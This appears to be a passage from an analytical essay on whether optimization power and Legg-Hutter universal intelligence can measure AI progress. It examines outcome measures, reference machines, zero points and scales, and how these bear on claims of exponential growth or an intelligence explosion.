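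### Counting settings or counting switches

Suppose an agent wants as many of the panel's 20 switches on as possible and turns them all on. If every setting counts equally, only one in 1,048,576 is this good, so the result is worth 20 bits. But we can also describe the panel by how many switches are on, from 0 to 20. If each of these 21 numbers counts equally, the same result is worth log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits.

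| Switches on | Bits if every setting counts equally | Bits if every number counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 17 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 4.4 |

Each setting should count equally if a random try means tossing a coin for each switch, but each possible number of switches turned on should count equally if it means drawing a number from 0 to 20 and turning on that many. The definition gives no reason to prefer either method.

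If preferences stay fixed, changing how outcomes are weighted can't reverse the order of two results, because every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one. But it can reverse the order of two agents whose results depend on chance. Suppose one agent always turns on 17 of 20 switches, while another has an even chance of turning on all 20 or none. If every setting of the switches counts equally, the second agent has the higher expected score (10.0 bits against 9.6). If every number of switches turned on counts equally, it has the lower one (2.2 bits against 2.4).

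The score also depends on how many bad outcomes are on the list. An agent asked for the smallest whole number in a range scores 10 bits by answering 1 if the range ends at 1,024, and 20 bits if it ends at 1,048,576. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of compressing the human genome. Searching all programs smaller than ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching all those smaller than one, but the larger space gives the same solution more bits. Adding details that the agent doesn't care about leaves the score unchanged. Ten extra on/off switches, for example, multiply both the number of good settings and the total by 1,024, so the fraction stays the same.

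### Small targets that are easy to hit

Legg, who helped define universal intelligence, objected to optimization power in the comments on *Optimization*. If a huge space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope that leads to the best point, even a tiny target in it is easy to hit. If the structure is missing or misleading, a searcher may never hit a larger target in a smaller space. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to the origin. Extending the range or adding dimensions can make the space arbitrarily large without making the task harder.

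A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two tasks with the same chance of random success. One is to find the number that must be added to *x* to get *z*, which is just subtraction. The other is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and no known method is fast for every formula. A basic calculator program and a machine that could quickly solve every such formula would then score the same number of bits.

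Yudkowsky replied to Legg that a different outcome measure could account for some of this. The order in which a searcher tries options acts like a measure that gives the most weight to those tried first, and people call a solution obvious when it comes early. Such a measure would give obvious solutions a high probability, so they would be worth few bits. But he added that anyone who replaces equal weighting in this way brings their own intelligence into the problem. Legg made a similar point to a commenter who wanted to convert hard search spaces into easy ones. Sorting the options by desirability makes the best one trivial to find, but whoever sorts them has already solved the problem.

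What counts as obvious also depends on the observer. Yudkowsky notes that a solution obvious to a person may be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. He thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress. They take human competence as the starting point, so a program that misses obvious solutions looks stupid to them, even if its results are far better than random noise. An outcome measure based on what people find obvious would therefore make human ability the standard again.

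Yudkowsky's main defence was that the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used to solve it are different things. Legg replied that Yudkowsky had proposed the bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind. Legg is right, although Yudkowsky's distinction does make the definition consistent.

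### Preferences inferred from behaviour

An observer usually has to infer an agent's preferences. Hanson commented on *Optimization* that without limits on the possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimizing some preferences, though this didn't seem to him to be much of a problem in practice. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* makes the same point about formal agents. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, because we can choose one that rewards only what the policy does.

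Any object can be a perfect optimizer by this method. If a stone falls on the panel and leaves the switches in some setting, we can say that the stone preferred that setting to all others and give it 20 bits, the highest possible score. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* considered testing an agent against every possible goal and keeping the goal with the highest score, but saw that this would tend to show that everyone's goal is to uphold the laws of physics and that everyone succeeds perfectly. The number of bits would still depend on the list of outcomes, since this goal is worth 0 bits if every outcome on the list obeys physics and about 30 bits if only one in a billion does.

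Yudkowsky answered Hanson that assumed preferences must help with prediction. Most optimizers can meet this requirement because their preferences are stable, and similar optimizers, such as humans, often want similar things. The stone fails the test because naming its supposed favourite setting takes 20 bits, which cancels the 20 bits saved in describing the result. An agent that reaches the same setting ten times from different starting points passes, because a 20-bit description of its preference replaces a 200-bit description of the results.

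A panel with jammed switches would also pass, so Yudkowsky adds the condition that no description without goals is better. For example, if a coin always lands heads, we can say so without giving it a goal. He admits that this condition depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to think of the person as having goals.

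*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns the idea of prediction into a score. Its example is a mouse looking for cheese, with a model that contains the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and whether the mouse gets the cheese. To test the hypothesis that the mouse cares about getting the cheese, one works out how a mouse with this goal should move and measures how well this predicts the actual mouse's movement. The score doesn't measure how improbable the mouse's success was.

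Even when an agent's preferences are known, they limit its score. If every setting of 20 switches counts equally, an agent that wants as many on as possible scores 20 bits for turning them all on, while an agent that is equally happy with any setting that has at least ten on scores only 0.8 bits for the same result.

Armstrong also objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied with a problem in which solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to find one of these, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter concluded that the problem is easy to solve approximately, not that the AI is weak. This defence of the definition is reasonable,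 but the example confirms that a large gain in bits can make almost no practical difference.

### The world without the agent

One way to choose the outcome measure is to ask what would have happened without the agent. A summary quoted in MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) defines the power of a process as the improbability that its goals would be fulfilled if it were not present. For the panel, one could find out what happens without the agent by leaving it out many times and recording where the switches end up.

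In other cases, it is unclear what the agent's absence means. If the chess champion Garry Kasparov disappears from a game, his clock runs out and he loses, so a win has zero probability without him and is worth infinitely many bits. If we instead imagine a club player in his place, who might have won one such game in 1,024, Kasparov's win is worth 10 bits. It is worth only 1 bit if we imagine another grandmaster, who might have won half of them. Any agent that wants above all to survive also gets infinitely many bits for succeeding, because it can't survive in a world where it doesn't exist.

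The default also determines how many bits each agent or tool is credited with when several are involved. Suppose a person and a search program find the best setting of the panel together, and the setting would have been random if either had been missing. Each is credited with 20 bits, although together they achieved only 20. If either could have found the setting alone, removing just one changes nothing, so each is credited with 0 bits.

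A commenter on *Optimization* whom Yudkowsky called Will raised several cases of this kind. Will thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but perhaps only a wooden bicycle on a desert island. He also imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which had enough energy nearby to get out, and asked how much of the surroundings should count as part of the optimizer. He also asked whether the creator of an AI is as powerful as the AI. Yudkowsky answered that this is partly why he speaks of "optimization processes" instead of optimizers. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew. The whole process can then be given a score, but this doesn't determine how to divide the score among its parts.

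Resources can affect optimization power more than ability does. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that a village idiot who learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account would have vastly more optimization power than Einstein. Yudkowsky accepts that optimization power is the ability to shape the world, so a person who loses their limbs also loses some of it. He reserves "intelligence" for using resources efficiently.

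### How one observed bit can be worth many

The bank password shows how a little knowledge can greatly increase a score. We can add a lock to the panel by tossing a coin and asking the agent to say how it landed. If the answer is right, the panel keeps the agent's setting. If not, it moves to the worst setting, which is worth 0 bits. An agent that always chooses the best setting then averages 10 bits if it can't see the coin and gets 20 if it can. Observing one bit therefore adds 10 bits of optimization, and it would add 1,000 on a panel with 2,000 switches.

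The pseudonymous dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, discusses a similar lock, which came up in an answer to a question from Wentworth. One observed bit can unlock any number of bits of optimization. But an agent with the key must also know how the lock works, and dr s tries to count this knowledge too.

In dr s's model, the world is a string of bits that changes by reversible rules, which never destroy information. A simple rule swaps two bits depending on the values of two others, so it must name four positions. In a string of a million bits, each position takes 20 bits to name. Controlling 1,000 bits by separate rules would therefore require 80,000 bits of knowledge, far more than the optimization gained. If the rules follow a regular pattern, however, a loop can describe them all in about 90 bits. The laws of physics are also very regular, so dr s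 doubts that a general theorem limits how much optimization a given amount of knowledge allows. A small observation can have a huge effect, but only in a world already set up to respond to it, as a lock is to its key.

One commenter objected that setting up the lock took most of the optimization, so whoever operates it should get credit for just one bit. Who gets the credit again depends on the choice of default. The person with the key gets all of it if the lock would have been there anyway, but otherwise the builder should get some.

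### Deadlines and speed

A score also needs a time limit. In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic again raised the complaint that exhaustive search gets the maximum score. Another commenter replied that an AI due to be destroyed in a year would score zero if its search had produced nothing by then. The critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores. The commenter accepted this and suggested scoring a complete system, including its code, hardware and available power, instead of an algorithm alone.

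In a comment on MinibearRex's post, Richard Kennaway asked whether optimization power should be a rate, measured in bits per second. He then objected that doubling a machine's clock speed would double its score, yet a desk calculator would not become intelligent even if it ran a billion times faster.

The effect of speed depends on whether bits are counted at a fixed deadline or per second. A blind search that runs a thousand times faster can make a thousand times as many tries before the deadline, which adds about 10 bits to its result if the task is large enough. If the same machine solves a long series of identical tasks, the speed-up instead multiplies its bits per second by a thousand.

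### Measures that agree within a fixed margin

For some pairs of outcome measures, the scores can never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. Suppose that neither of two measures, P and Q, ever assigns a set of outcomes more than 2^c times the probability that the other assigns it. If S is the set of outcomes at least as good as the agent's, then P(S) and Q(S) differ by at most a factor of 2^c, so the scores −log₂ P(S) and −log₂ Q(S) differ by at most c bits. Expected scores also differ by at most c bits, because the average of differences no larger than c is no larger than c.

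Universal distributions over outcomes meet this condition. Such a distribution gives each outcome the probability that a reference machine will print a description of it when fed random bits. If c bits are enough to translate programs between two machines in either direction, their probabilities for any outcome or set of outcomes differ by at most a factor of 2^c, so the scores differ by at most c bits. Some programs never print anything, so the probabilities add up to less than 1 and even the worst outcome scores above zero. Dividing by the total brings that score back to zero, but can double the maximum difference between machines to 2c bits.

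If translating between two machines takes 300 bits and we don't divide by the total, a result that scores a million bits on one machine scores between 999,700 and 1,000,300 on the other. But a 300-bit margin is far larger than a 20-bit result, so the guarantee is useful only for very large scores.

Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) recommends a universal distribution for comparing policies, so that goals that need more complex policies take more optimization power. Applied to outcomes, such a distribution assigns few bits to simple results. Turning on every switch of a million-switch panel counts as a million bits if all settings have equal weight. But if a 100-bit program can print a million ones, the same result counts as at most 100 bits under the universal distribution. This only partly answers Legg's objection about easy targets, because a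 result that is simple to describe can still be extremely hard to find, such as the output of a short program that runs for a billion years.

Universal distributions are also uncomputable. An estimate of the number of bits can only fall as a search finds more programs, and nobody can tell how far it remains above the true value.

Computable outcome measures have no such guarantee. The two ways of counting differ by 15.6 bits on a panel with 20 switches and by 990 bits on one with 1,000, and the gap keeps growing as switches are added. No computable distribution over infinitely many outcomes can stay within a fixed margin of a universal one. A short program containing the number n can find the first outcome whose probability under the computable distribution is below 2^−n. For large n, the universal distribution therefore gives this outcome a far higher probability than the computable one.

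### The ceiling on finite tasks

On a finite task, no agent can score higher than the best outcome allows. Two agents that both find the best setting of the 20-switch panel earn 20 bits each, even if one of them could also have solved a panel with a thousand switches. Yudkowsky describes a program that provably plays perfect checkers as the "maximally powerful" optimizer for the game, so even a more capable program can't score higher at it.

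The maximum number of bits can be very low. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. Even if the AI vaporised the coin and then built a structure around a star to power a search of the universe for signs that it had been tricked, it would score only about 1 bit.

Adding more panels raises the maximum score, but two agents that solve every panel still tie. Universal intelligence avoids such ties at the top because it includes infinitely many environments, so there is always a computable agent with a higher score.

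Optimization power can also have no upper limit if a task has infinitely many outcomes, but the outcomes can't all be given equal probability, and the result depends heavily on the distribution used instead. Suppose an agent has to name the largest whole number it can before a deadline. If the default distribution gives each positive whole number k a probability of 1/2^k, naming 1,024 is worth 1,023 bits. If it gives k a probability of 1/(k(k + 1)), the same answer is worth 10 bits. Naming 2,048 is worth 2,047 bits under the first distribution and 11 bits under the second.

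## Could either score show that intelligence is growing exponentially?

Universal intelligence can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 1. An agent that starts at 0.001 can double its score only nine times. This is awkward for Legg and Hutter, who wanted an absolute measure partly because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Two scores can differ by that much only if the lower one is very close to zero.

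Scores are also limited at the low end. Some environments give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so no agent can score exactly 0, as Leike and Hutter point out. If these environments have 5 percent of the total weight, every agent scores at least 0.05, and the best possible agent is less than 20 times as intelligent as the worst. With the symmetric weights that give a random agent a score of 1/2, no machine could be twice as intelligent as one that acts at random.

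Absolute gains are also limited, because they must add up to less than 1. A gain of 0.01 per year can't last a century, and gains that grow from there must end sooner. Any endless series of improvements must eventually slow down. This slowdown follows from the formula alone, so it wouldn't be evidence that machines had become harder to improve.

One way to allow for exponential growth is to measure how far an agent is from the maximum score. Nobody has calculated the universal intelligence of three successive machines, but suppose they score 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 out of a maximum of 1.

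| Scale | First machine | Second | Third | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | Gains shrink |
| −log₂(1 − score) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Gains stay the same |
| 1/(1 − score) | 2 | 4 | 8 | Doubles each time |

All three scales rank the machines in the same order. The last has some merit, since engineers often judge a system by how rarely it fails, and here the missing reward halves each time. But it is equally reasonable to count each halving as one equal step, as the logarithm does. Legg and Hutter's definition gives no reason to prefer either scale.

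The true maximum is AIXI's score, which is below 1 by an amount that nobody can calculate exactly. If it were 0.9, the three machines would fall short of it by 0.4, 0.15 and 0.025. One divided by the shortfall would grow by a factor of 2.7 from the first machine to the second and by a factor of 6 from the second to the third, instead of doubling each time as it does in the table.

### What a difference in score means

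There is a good reason not to stretch the score. An agent could toss a coin before it starts and then behave like one of two other agents for the whole interaction. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) formally constructs such mixtures, with any weights, and proves that a mixture's score is the weighted average of the scores of its parts.

This gives differences in score a meaning in terms of what agents achieve. Suppose agents A, B and C score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The gain from B to C is twice the gain from A to B, which means that B does exactly as well overall as an agent that behaves like C one time in three and like A the rest of the time. Progress from A to B to C speeds up if B scores lower than an agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to behave like A or C, and slows down if B scores higher.

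On the stretched scales, a mixture of machines doesn't always score the average of its members' scores. A fair-coin mixture of the machines that score 0.5 and 0.875 scores 0.6875. On the logarithmic scale, the two machines score 1 and 3, which average 2, but the mixture scores about 1.7. Anyone who wants mixtures to score the average can therefore change only the scale's zero and unit. So once the weights of the environments are fixed, universal intelligence is on an interval scale, which is enough for claims about absolute growth but not percentage growth.

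### Where is zero?

Suppose three machines score 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, so that the score grows by 9 percent and then by 17 percent. If the total reward in each environment ran from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1, each score *x* would become 2*x* − 1. The machines would then score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, doubling each time, although they behave exactly as before. The second gain is twice the first on both scales, so rescaling doesn't affect the ratio between the gains.

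If an interaction can end early, moving the zero can change how an agent should act as well as changing percentages. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a slot machine. A player should never leave a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. In Leike and Hutter's version of the score, environments can stop responding, and the agent then gets no further reward. Stopping is the worst outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore change what AIXI does and which of two agents scores higher.

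Alexander and Hutter offer a less arbitrary zero. They admit environments that punish as well as reward, which enlarges the class and is more than a change of units. They then require each environment to have a mirror image of the same complexity, with rewards and punishments swapped. A reference machine that meets this requirement is easy to build from an ordinary one by adding a bit to the front of every program. The bit determines whether rewards and punishments are swapped.

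On such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. An agent that repeats one action, for example, loses in the mirror image of an environment whatever it wins by luck in the original. This zero gives ratios a meaning, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to behave like another agent or to ignore rewards gets half the other agent's score. If growth percentages need a zero, this is the best candidate for universal intelligence.

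Strangely, though, it gives a score of 0 to an agent that perfectly follows instructions in its observations without ever checking its rewards, because the same instructions lead to punishment in the mirror image. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* presents a related paradox in which certain agents all score 0 under one version of the measure, even though some of them outperform others in a certain sense. If a series of machines includes such agents, the percentage growth from their scores is undefined until a machine gets a score other than 0.

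Scores can also be negative. A series that runs −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 gains 0.3 each time, but its growth across zero can't be expressed as a percentage. Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign, because someone who knew that an agent reliably collected punishments could get good results from it by swapping its rewards and punishments. They regard the score without its sign as an equally valid measure of something different, an agent's ability to push its rewards to either extreme. On that measure, the same series becomes 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, so intelligence falls by three quarters and then doubles.

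It can be impossible to determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which the sign of the score depends on whether the agent can identify programs that eventually halt. A general method for finding the sign would solve the halting problem. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this difficulty.

### The same agents in the same order

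Even after a zero is chosen, the score still depends on how the environments are weighted. Suppose that three successive agents are tested in a maze and a card game, and each agent does better than the one before in both. Changing the weights can't change the agents' ranking, but it can turn acceleration in their scores into deceleration.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
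| Reward in the maze | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2, then 0.1 |
| Reward in the card game | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1, then 0.4 |
| Score if the maze has weight 0.8 and the card game 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.18, then 0.16 |
| Score if the maze has weight 0.2 and the card game 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.12, then 0.34 |

No choice of weights can put A above B or B above C. But progress slows down with one set of weights, where relative growth falls from 100 percent to 44 percent, and speeds up with the other, where it rises from 100 percent to 142 percent.

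The trend reverses when the maze has three quarters of the weight. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the maze is 2 bits simpler than the card game. If a new reference machine makes the shortest program for the maze one bit longer, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the gains are 0.17 and then 0.20. This one-bit change reverses the trend, and Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits.

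A full measure has to include every computable environment, but the trend still depends on how the environments are weighted. By Leike and Hutter's mixing lemma, a universal prior can put 99.9 percent of its weight on the maze and the card game, in either proportion, which leaves the other environments too little weight to change the result.

The same lemma gives a more general result for any three deterministic agents A, B and C, provided that B and C at some point choose different actions in the same situation. Leike and Hutter show how to build an environment that rewards one of these choices forever and punishes the other. If the prior puts almost all its weight on such an environment, the gain from B to C is larger than the gain from A to B when the environment favours C, and smaller when it favours B. Every such series therefore has a universal prior on which intelligence accelerates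 and another on which it doesn't.

A shorter list of environments can give a firmer answer. If the second gain is larger than the first in every environment on the list, intelligence accelerates whatever the weights are, so a tester doesn't have to choose them. But the trend can't last long in any environment, because no reward can exceed 1.

### Growth in bits

Optimization power has more room to grow on tasks without a ceiling, such as naming as large a number as possible before a deadline. If each year's machine names a number twice as large as the previous year's, how fast optimization power grows in bits depends on the outcome measure.

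| Default chance of a number at least as large as *k* | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | Trend in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^(*k* − 1) | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 | Roughly doubles |
| 1/*k* | 10 | 11 | 12 | Gains stay the same |
| 1/(1 + log₂ *k*) | 3.459 | 3.585 | 3.700 | Gains shrink |

The three rows describe the same machines and the same answers, but optimization power grows exponentially, linearly or more slowly than linearly, depending on what counts as a random try.

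Universal distributions do better in this respect, because changing the reference machine changes a score by at most a fixed number of bits. That change can still hide or create exponential growth when scores are small. If the limit is 8 bits, scores of 10, 20 and 40 on one machine could be 18, 28 and 32 on another. The first series doubles at each step, while the gains in the second fall from 10 bits to 4. The same limit matters much less for scores of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, which would still double at each step to within about 1 percent.

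Absolute growth accelerates when the second gain is larger than the first. Changing each of three scores by up to *c* bits can change the difference between the gains by up to 4*c*, since the middle score counts in both. With a margin of 8 bits, acceleration is certain only if the second gain is more than 32 bits larger. With a margin of 300 bits, it has to be more than 1,200 bits larger, so scores of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 could become 700, 2,300 and 3,700, where the gain falls from 1,600 bits to 1,400.

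If optimization power scores keep rising without limit, the fixed margin by which reference machines can disagree becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the scores, so an exponential growth rate eventually comes out the same on every machine. This requires tasks that never run out and scores that really do keep rising, which is harder than it sounds. Universal intelligence offers no comparable guarantee that growth rates will agree across machines.

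On a universal distribution, a result that an *n*-bit program can print scores at most *n* bits. If a program keeps rewriting itself on a computer with no outside input, anyone could reproduce its result after a given round from the original program, a description of the computer and the round number. If the program and the computer together take 10,000 bits to describe, the result scores at most about 10,030 bits after a million rounds and about 10,050 after a trillion. Letting the program use coin tosses would raise this limit on the average score by less than 2 bits.

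The limit holds however cleverly the program rewrites itself. It could keep doubling its bits only by taking in more and more data from outside. Universal distributions therefore give a reliable long-run growth rate, but they show almost no growth for a program that improves itself without outside data. An outcome measure that counts all settings of a row of switches equally doesn't impose this limit, but then the growth rate again depends on the choice of measure.

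Even with a fixed outcome measure, people can disagree about whether growth is exponential. Suppose three successive machines score 10, 20 and 30 bits. The number of bits grows linearly, but the improbability of the results grows exponentially, because blind search would need about a thousand tries to match the first, a million to match the second and a billion to match the third. If the scores were 10, 20 and 40 bits, the number of bits would grow exponentially and the number of tries would grow far faster, from about a thousand to a million to a trillion.

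The choice matters a great deal for predictions based on hardware. A blind searcher that makes twice as many tries each year gains only about one bit a year, so exponential growth in computing speed produces linear growth in bits. To go from 10 bits to 20, the searcher would have to become a thousand times faster, and to go from 20 to 40 it would have to become a million times faster again.

The main argument for bits is that they add up across independent tasks, whereas numbers of tries multiply. This is a reason to use bits for totals over many tasks, but someone who wants to know how much blind search a machine can replace has an equally good reason to use the number of tries. "Intelligence is growing exponentially" could mean exponential growth in either measure, and these are very different claims.

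### Scores that are not ordinary numbers

Growth in a bounded score eventually slows, and growth in an unbounded score depends on the choice of scale. These problems suggest that real numbers may be the wrong tool for measuring intelligence, and *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) argues that they may be. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of any fixed positive size will take you past any number. Not everything that people rank has this property.

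One of Alexander's examples is the running time of algorithms, which grows with the size of the problem rather than over the years. On large problems, an algorithm whose running time grows like *n*² is far slower than one whose time grows like *n*, *n*³ is far slower again, and so on without end. An algorithm whose running time grows like 2ⁿ is eventually slower than every algorithm in this series, however high the power. Mathematical theories can form a similar endless series, in which each theory can prove that the one before it is free of contradictions, and a further theory can prove this of the whole series at once.

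Alexander thinks it plausible that intelligence is also like this. There might be an endless series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another machine significantly more intelligent than all of them. He proves that no real-valued score can then rise by at least some fixed amount for every significant improvement and only for those. If the score ranks the machines correctly, its gains along the series must shrink towards zero, even though each machine is still a significant improvement on the last.

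For this reason, a flattening curve is not a reliable sign that progress is ending. Alexander adds that once scores have flattened, even tiny measurement errors would obscure the differences between machines. He suggests that this might help explain why scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among highly intelligent people.

But Alexander says only that it is plausible that intelligence has this structure, and doesn't show that it does. His result also assumes that significant improvements have a minimum size. The scores 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep rising forever but stay below 1, so ordinary numbers can rank an endless series of improvements. Someone who thinks that halving the missing reward is always significant would count every step in this series as significant, even though the gains in score get smaller.

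As an alternative, Alexander has proposed using ordinals to measure the intelligence of machines that know mathematical facts. Ordinals continue the series 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on beyond all the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal is written ω, and the next is ω + 1. A machine at ω would rank above every machine with a finite score, however many times that score doubled.

However, ordinals don't support the arithmetic that growth rates require. Adding one item to the end of an infinite list of length ω gives ω + 1, but adding it to the beginning gives ω again, so it is unclear what a gain of one unit means. Doubling is unclear too, because two such lists placed end to end are longer than ω, but a single list in which every item appears twice in a row is still only ω long. With an ordinal measure, the claim that a machine had passed every finite level could be true or false, but intelligence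 would have no well-defined doubling time.

### Choosing a convention openly

A defender of either measure can reply that every measurement rests on conventions. The length of the metre is arbitrary, but we can still use it to measure a child's growth. On this view, researchers should publish one reference machine or outcome measure, one zero point and one time limit, and use them for every system they test. A claim such as "the score doubled in two years" would then be true or false, and other people could check it.

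Legg and Veness say that there is no canonical universal machine and that the choice of machine can significantly affect the results. For their sampling test, they chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. They allowed 1,000 computing steps per cycle and rewards from −100 to 100. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the rewards, which gives random agents an expected score of zero. Because scores can't exceed 100, a machine that scores 60 can't double its score, but growth from 10 to 20 is a definite result that anyone can try to reproduce.

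Alexander and Hutter are also relaxed about the choice of reference machine, and suggest that different machines might measure different kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would measure something close to chess ability.

Unlike replacing the metre with another unit of length, changing the reference machine can alter a trend, because it multiplies the weights of different environments by different numbers. Legg and Veness explain that a language like Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, so developers could raise their scores fastest by working on those. A language like Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. Two laboratories using different languages could therefore measure opposite trends in the same series of machines.

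Mach's disagreeing thermometers are a closer parallel. People could have settled on mercury, but a law about heat engines gave temperature a better scale. The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures it runs between, whatever fluid it uses. In kelvin, this share is one minus the colder temperature divided by the hotter one, so an engine that runs between 400 and 300 kelvin can convert at most 25 percent. Using the same temperatures in Celsius (127 and 27 degrees) gives 79 percent, which is wrong. Heat and work can be measured without first choosing a temperature scale, so the law determines a zero and gives temperature ratios a physical meaning.

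A similar law for intelligence would have to connect the score with something we can measure independently, such as time, energy or money. It would also have to hold for machines of very different designs, and take its simple form on only one scale. The two measures' existing laws don't meet these conditions. Blind search needs about 2ⁿ tries to find a result worth *n* bits, but this is true of every outcome measure, because the tries are draws from whichever measure one has chosen. The rule that a mixture of agents gets the average of their scores also holds for any set of weights.

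*Universal Agent Mixtures* proves that for a large class of intelligence measures, there is a single environment in which every agent's expected total reward equals its intelligence. Choosing a reference machine for such a measure therefore amounts to choosing one environment, and saying that intelligence has doubled means that agents' expected total reward in that environment has doubled.

Legg and Veness mention that the reference machine could resemble the structure of the real world, so that the weight of each challenge matched the probability of meeting it. That choice would rest on facts, but they started with a very simple machine because realistic ones are far harder to develop. Realistic weights would make the score much more relevant to what machines can do in practice. But the challenges that agents meet change over time, partly because of the machines themselves. If researchers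 kept the weights up to date, the score of a machine that never changed could rise or fall, much as a person's IQ depends on how everyone else performs. If they fixed the weights at their values for a certain year, the measured growth rate would depend on the year they picked.

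## What do arguments for an intelligence explosion measure in practice?

Most arguments for an intelligence explosion describe growth in something easier to measure than universal intelligence or optimization power, usually a quantity such as computing speed or efficiency. These quantities have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that they doubled, but it is difficult to derive a claim about intelligence from that.

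### Faster computers

One of the earliest growth models came from Ray Solomonoff, who invented the ideal predictor that AIXI builds on. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) predicted dates for a series of milestones, including machines that improve themselves. Toby Ord (2026) explains how the growth would work in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. If AI systems take over the research, each doubling also doubles the speed at which they work, so the next one takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and infinitely many fit into four years.

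One objection is that research gets harder. Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that hardware kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. If hardware performance doubled every two years, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. But that increase alone wouldn't stop the explosion in Solomonoff's model, because researchers who work twice as fast can keep up with a task that is 14 percent longer. It would take about 4.7 years instead of 4.

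A limit on how quickly each round of improvement can happen is a more serious obstacle. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth in discrete rounds can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks such shrinking is very unlikely, since designing and producing faster chips always takes time. If no doubling could take less than a month, the doubling time in Solomonoff's model would fall from 24 months to 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, and then stay at 1. Speed would then double every month, which is extremely fast but only exponential growth.

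This model describes growth in speed, and Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. Suppose a computer simulates an entire society and then runs faster. The inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If only an agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what it can do with the information it has. In a world of only tic-tac-toe games, a speed explosion cannot produce an intelligence explosion because perfect play is easy to learn.

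Speed also has little effect on the formal measures. Greater speed alone does not raise universal intelligence, and doubling the speed of a blind search adds only about one bit of optimization power.

Economic growth can also be measured without measuring intelligence. Hutter quotes Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks machine intelligence might shorten the doubling time to a month or a week. That claim is about the effects of intelligence, so it could be tested even if nobody ever found a way to measure intelligence itself.

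### Proportionate improvements

David Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity avoids defining intelligence. According to Hutter, Chalmers argues that something like intelligence exists, that many cognitive abilities correlate with it, and that intelligence might explode because these abilities might. A key premise, the proportionality thesis, is that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this lets each machine design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor will be a thousand times as intelligent as the original.

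Percentage increases in intelligence are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which Chalmers doesn't provide. Universal intelligence can't support Chalmers's thesis, even though it has a fixed zero, because its scores have an upper limit and so can't keep rising by 10 percent.

To support the thesis, Chalmers says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human made a large difference to what they designed, since Turing's work led to the computer. Thorstad objects that one case from the early days of computing can't show that progress will continue at the same rate through many generations of machines. He also points out that the example is about design ability rather than intelligence, and that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. It is also not obvious that the difference in design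 ability was small, and we can't settle this without a scale for design ability.

### Design effort and recalcitrance

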